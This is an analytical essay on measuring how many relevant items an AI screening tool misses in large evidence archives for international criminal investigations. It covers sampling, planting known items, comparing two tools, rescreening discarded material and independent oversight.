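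The experts examine the original page images and recordings in random order. The control team can read the 50 relevant items mixed with about 1,500 irrelevant ones that the tool flagged, rather than all 25,000. This makes relevant items about as common as they were in the reviewers' queue. Ten people could finish in about half a day. But with so few relevant items, a difference of three or four between the control team and the reviewers could easily be chance.

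Fifty relevant items are also too few to divide into groups, since perhaps two or three of them will be exculpatory. The plan needs extra samples for those, and for any language the tool may handle badly:

| Sample drawn from | Relevant items to find | Items to read | Working days for ten readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 50 | 25,000 | 8 |
| 50,000 items naming the suspect, his unit or the place | 14 exculpatory | 17,500 | 6 |
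| 30,000 items in a second language | 14 | 7,000 | 2 |

The table assumes that 40 of the 50,000 items are exculpatory and that relevant items are as common in the second language as elsewhere. Either of the smaller samples supports 80% recall only if the tool flagged all 14. Each guarantee holds separately at 95% confidence.

The three samples together take about as long to read as the 50,000 items the tool flagged, so validation roughly doubles the work. Many institutions won't be able to do that for every case. They can still report plain counts, such as three of four exculpatory items found, and add that the numbers are too small to support any guarantee.

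When a civil review fails its test, the model protocol calls for more review and another test, as the Broiler Chicken order did. Ahmadia and colleagues list possible repairs, including a lower cut-off, a new prompt and a targeted review of the categories where errors cluster. They warn teams to test again rather than assume the repair worked.

A criminal archive needs a stricter default, under which unread items stay in the queue and nobody reports them as screened until the review passes. If the tool fails in only one language, only its discards in that language return to the queue. The plan must also fix the number of attempts, because repeated testing gives a bad tool more chances to pass. With two attempts, each on a fresh sample, the pass mark rises from 45 to 46 of the 50. A tool that fails both can still rank items but should no longer exclude any. Investigators should search the discards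 even after a pass if the sample contains an important page of a kind nobody expected, to look for others like it.

To document the test, Grossman and Cormack would give the requesting party a table of every sampled document, with its group and the expert's label. Ahmadia and colleagues would also keep the readers' qualifications, the raw counts and any repairs. An atrocity archive should add the software version, the prompt or training examples, every item's score and every refusal by the model. It should also record the random seed so that an auditor could draw the same sample again. The institution should lock a dated copy of the targets before testing.

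According to Ahmadia and colleagues, a party in a civil case can usually expect to hand over its validation methods and results if someone challenges the review. Few people outside an investigating body know enough to make such a challenge, so the body should publish its totals without being asked and reserve the item-by-item table for auditors and courts.

### Planting known items

A random sample contains few examples of rare kinds of evidence. To test whether screening finds them, a team can plant examples that it already knows are relevant and count how many the screening identifies. The model civil protocol has no such step, so this is another proposal.

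The team collects genuine items that investigators found without the tool, perhaps in other cases. It adds them to a test copy of the archive, as original scans or recordings, and runs every stage as usual. Reviewers then receive the flagged ones mixed with ordinary items, without knowing which are planted. The team must never add planted items to the evidence repository itself, because a defence lawyer could then question the origin of everything else in it.

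Testing the tool with 60 planted items avoids the roughly 30,000 readings it would have taken to find that many relevant items by random sampling. But people choose planted items from what they already know, so the test can overstate recall. Suppose the tool flags 54 of the 60, or 90%. If the 60 were a random sample of items of their kind, the result would support a recall of at least 81% for that kind. If 60% of the archive's relevant items resemble the planted ones, and the tool finds 90% of those but only 20% of the others, true recall is about 62%.

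Planting is therefore better for finding faults than for proving that a tool works. If the 60 planted items consisted of 20 typed orders, 20 recordings and 20 handwritten rosters, and all six misses were rosters, recall for rosters would be 70%. The team could then have people review handwritten pages while it looked for a better text-recognition program. It could also run the same 60 items every month. A sudden fall from 54 items found to 40 might show that a supplier had changed its model without notice.

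### Comparing two tools

Running a second tool over the same archive gives a rough estimate of how many relevant items both tools missed. Suppose tool A finds 800 relevant items and tool B finds 700, all confirmed by people, and 560 of the items were found by both tools.

Tool B found 560 of tool A's 800 items, or 70%. If B is just as good at finding the items that A missed, its recall over the whole archive is also 70%, and its 700 items are 70% of the total:

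estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (800 × 700) ÷ 560 = 1,000

Together the tools found 800 + 700 − 560 = 940 different items, so they missed about 60. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

Random error alone would put the number missed between about 40 and 80, but this range takes no account of the main weakness. Suppose the archive also holds 400 relevant handwritten pages that neither tool can read. None of the three counts changes, so the estimate is still 1,000, but the true total is 1,400 and the tools missed 460.

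The estimate is also too low if both tools merely do badly on the same items. In this example, each tool finds 90% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones, and within each group their misses are independent:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the archive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Found by each tool | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Found by both | 810 | 10 | 820 |
| Missed by both | 10 | 810 | 820 |
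| Estimated total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,220 |

The last column gives an estimate of 40 items missed by both tools, but the true number is 820. The tools agree often because both find the easy items, and the formula gives a low estimate of missed items when agreement is high. Separate estimates for easy and hard items would be right on average, but the team would need to know which items are hard. The estimate for hard items would also be unreliable. If the overlap had by chance been 5 or 15 instead of 10, the estimated total of hard items would have been 2,000 or about 670.

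The estimate can also be too high. If one tool is good with photographs and the other with text, they will find few of the same items, which inflates the estimate. Two language models reading the same extracted text are much more likely to miss the same items, which makes the estimate too low. A team using two such models should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. It has good reason to keep looking if the figure is high, and shouldn't stop just because it is low.

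Grossman and Cormack's protocol for comparing two review methods divides the collection into four groups: documents both methods accepted, documents only the first accepted, documents only the second accepted, and documents both rejected. An expert then labels 600 random documents from each group blind. In a million-item archive, about 4,700 relevant items could remain among those both methods rejected, even if the expert found none in that group's sample.

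The 50 relevant items in the reference sample are a better test. If the two-tool estimate were right, about three of them would have been missed by both tools. If both tools had missed the same 15, the team would know that the tools shared a serious blind spot, and could look at what those items had in common.

### Keeping discarded items and screening again

If an institution keeps the items its tool discards, a later search may find relevant ones that would otherwise be missed permanently. In the first example, tool B found 140 of the roughly 200 relevant items that tool A missed. An institution that ran A this year and B three years later would find those 140 three years late.

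The institution has to keep the original scans and recordings, because a better text-recognition program can't correct a page using only the old garbled text. It should keep the old scores as well. If a new model scored 10,000 of the 950,000 discarded items above the cut-off, ten reviewers could read them in under four days.

One reason to screen material again is that investigators have identified a new suspect, which makes pages naming a previously obscure officer relevant. The periodic searches that the IIIM runs for open requests already cover part of this rescreening. The IIIM has also developed automated ways of matching details from different sources in its repository to help find missing people. Similar matching could connect a roster and an order that look unimportant separately.

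A new theory of the crime can also change which evidence is relevant. If prosecutors stop trying to show that a commander was present and argue instead that he controlled the unit, routine radio logs may become central. The same can happen when the defence discloses an alibi.

A better model is also a reason to screen the archive again. The team can first test it with little effort on the 25,000 items that experts have already labelled. If it finds relevant items that the old model missed, it is worth running on the whole archive. The team then needs a fresh sample to support any new recall claim. An institution should also set a regular date for screening again, in case nobody notices one of these changes.

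Finding a page late is still much worse than finding it on time. The Rome Statute sets no time limit for prosecuting its crimes, but witnesses die, and a page may be hard to use without someone who can recognise the signature or explain an abbreviation. An incriminating page found after an acquittal may also come too late for that case, because Article 20 generally bars the court from trying someone again for conduct of which it has acquitted them. After a conviction, Article 84 lets the convicted person ask for a revision on the basis of important new evidence.

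The institution may close before anyone finds a missed page. Its successor would need the files, the scores and the agreements with the people who supplied the evidence. Some of the IIIM's sources must consent before it shares their material, so a successor might not receive everything. In May 2026, the IIIM held its first workshop in Damascus on preserving and managing large volumes of information. The participants included officials from Syrian national commissions and, according to the IIIM's announcement, the justice, interior and foreign ministries. Such training would matter if Syrian institutions later took over parts of the work.

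Documents are cheap to store, but video is expensive. A million one-megabyte scans fit on a one-terabyte drive, while three million videos averaging 100 megabytes need 300 terabytes, before any backup copies. Staff, security and software add to the cost. The IIIM estimated its funding gap for 2026 at $7.5 million, including $3.5 million for a possible presence in Syria. Keeping everything also means holding personal details of people unconnected to any crime.

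Political pressure can interrupt access too. According to the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*, sanctions now target the court as an institution as well as its elected officials. *Artificial Sanctions*, by the legal scholar Benjamin Thorne (2025), had already discussed what US sanctions could mean for the court's use of AI and digital evidence. If the court moves away from American technology, as Anderson says it needs to, it may transfer the evidence but leave the scores and prompts in the old system. Regular exports in an open format would reduce that risk.

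### Who could oversee the programme?

| Overseer | Access | Independence | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal quality unit | Can see the whole archive | Weak, because it shares managers and a budget with the reviewers | Adds little risk |
| Outside statistician | Can work from item numbers, scores and labels | Strong if the review team doesn't choose or pay them | Adds little risk, because they needn't see the evidence |
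| Judges | Can order disclosure once there is a case | Strong | Can restrict access and close hearings |
| Defence experts | Depends on the prosecution and the judges | Independent of the prosecution, but working for the accused | Could expose protected witnesses |

An internal unit can stop a review within a day of noticing a scanning fault. The IIIM already gives its analysts a checklist, part of its gender strategy, for finding blind spots and gaps in the evidence at each phase of a project. But an internal unit may find it hard to fail a review that its managers need finished.

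An outside statistician could draw the samples, keep the list of planted items and calculate the results. Grossman and Cormack advise lawyers who need margins of error and sample sizes to hire an expert. Ahmadia and colleagues think outside experts are worthwhile in high-stakes cases, where they can validate a review independently and testify about it. But a statistician can't tell from labels alone whether an expert reviewer misunderstood a duty roster, so someone independent who knows the conflict has to reread some of the items.

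The UN's IIIM and Myanmar mechanism already exchange knowledge about managing information and records. They could also lend each other experienced investigators to reread samples under UN confidentiality rules. Those investigators would need to know the other mechanism's languages, and staff in such a small field may be reluctant to criticise one another.

Judges have the most power, but they get involved late and may not welcome technical disputes. In the case against the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, the defence asked the ICC to require expert reports for the prosecution's digital evidence. *ICC rejects Duterte bid on digital evidence* (Millenas, 2026) reports that the judges refused because this could cause "needless delay" to the start of the trial. The request concerned evidence the prosecutors had submitted, so the decision doesn't settle what they must show about items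 they left unread. But it suggests that validation should be complete before a trial approaches, because a report that already exists is unlikely to delay the start.

Defence experts have the strongest motive to find missed exculpatory items, and they may know which documents should exist. Without seeing the archive, they could supply example rosters or leave slips. The statistician would plant these in the archive and report how many the tool found. Once there is a case, the defence should also receive the validation report and be able to label items sampled from the unrestricted part of the archive.

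The best arrangement would combine these overseers. The internal unit would run the tests, the statistician would hold the sample lists and sign the totals, and judges and defence experts would use the report in individual cases. Someone outside the review team has to appoint the statistician. The ICCBA has proposed an advisory board or protocol to vet the ICC prosecutor's partnerships with Microsoft and other technology companies, and such a board could make the appointment.

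### Existing rules on AI

The ICC prosecutor's office, the IIIM and the Myanmar mechanism do not appear to have published any rule requiring them to measure what an AI tool misses. The prosecutor's December 2025 policy on cyber-enabled crimes comes closest to the subject. According to a summary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the policy recognises that AI could facilitate international crimes and commits the office to stronger technical capacity for handling digital evidence. When the policy was in draft, the ICCBA asked for internal protocols on the forensic review of AI outputs.

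The ICC was still discussing the wider questions in March 2026, when it held a conference on AI with the European Society of International Law. The society's programme, *Artificial Intelligence and International Criminal Justice* (2026), lists keynote speeches by two of the court's judges, one on the ethical perils of AI-driven justice.

The IIIM's annual report of February 2026 describes a new data protection policy, based on rules for the whole UN Secretariat, but no policy on AI. The IIIM has also mapped how it processes personal data and identified areas that need impact assessments. These measures protect the people named in the archive, but staff could follow them fully and still use a tool that missed most of the relevant items.
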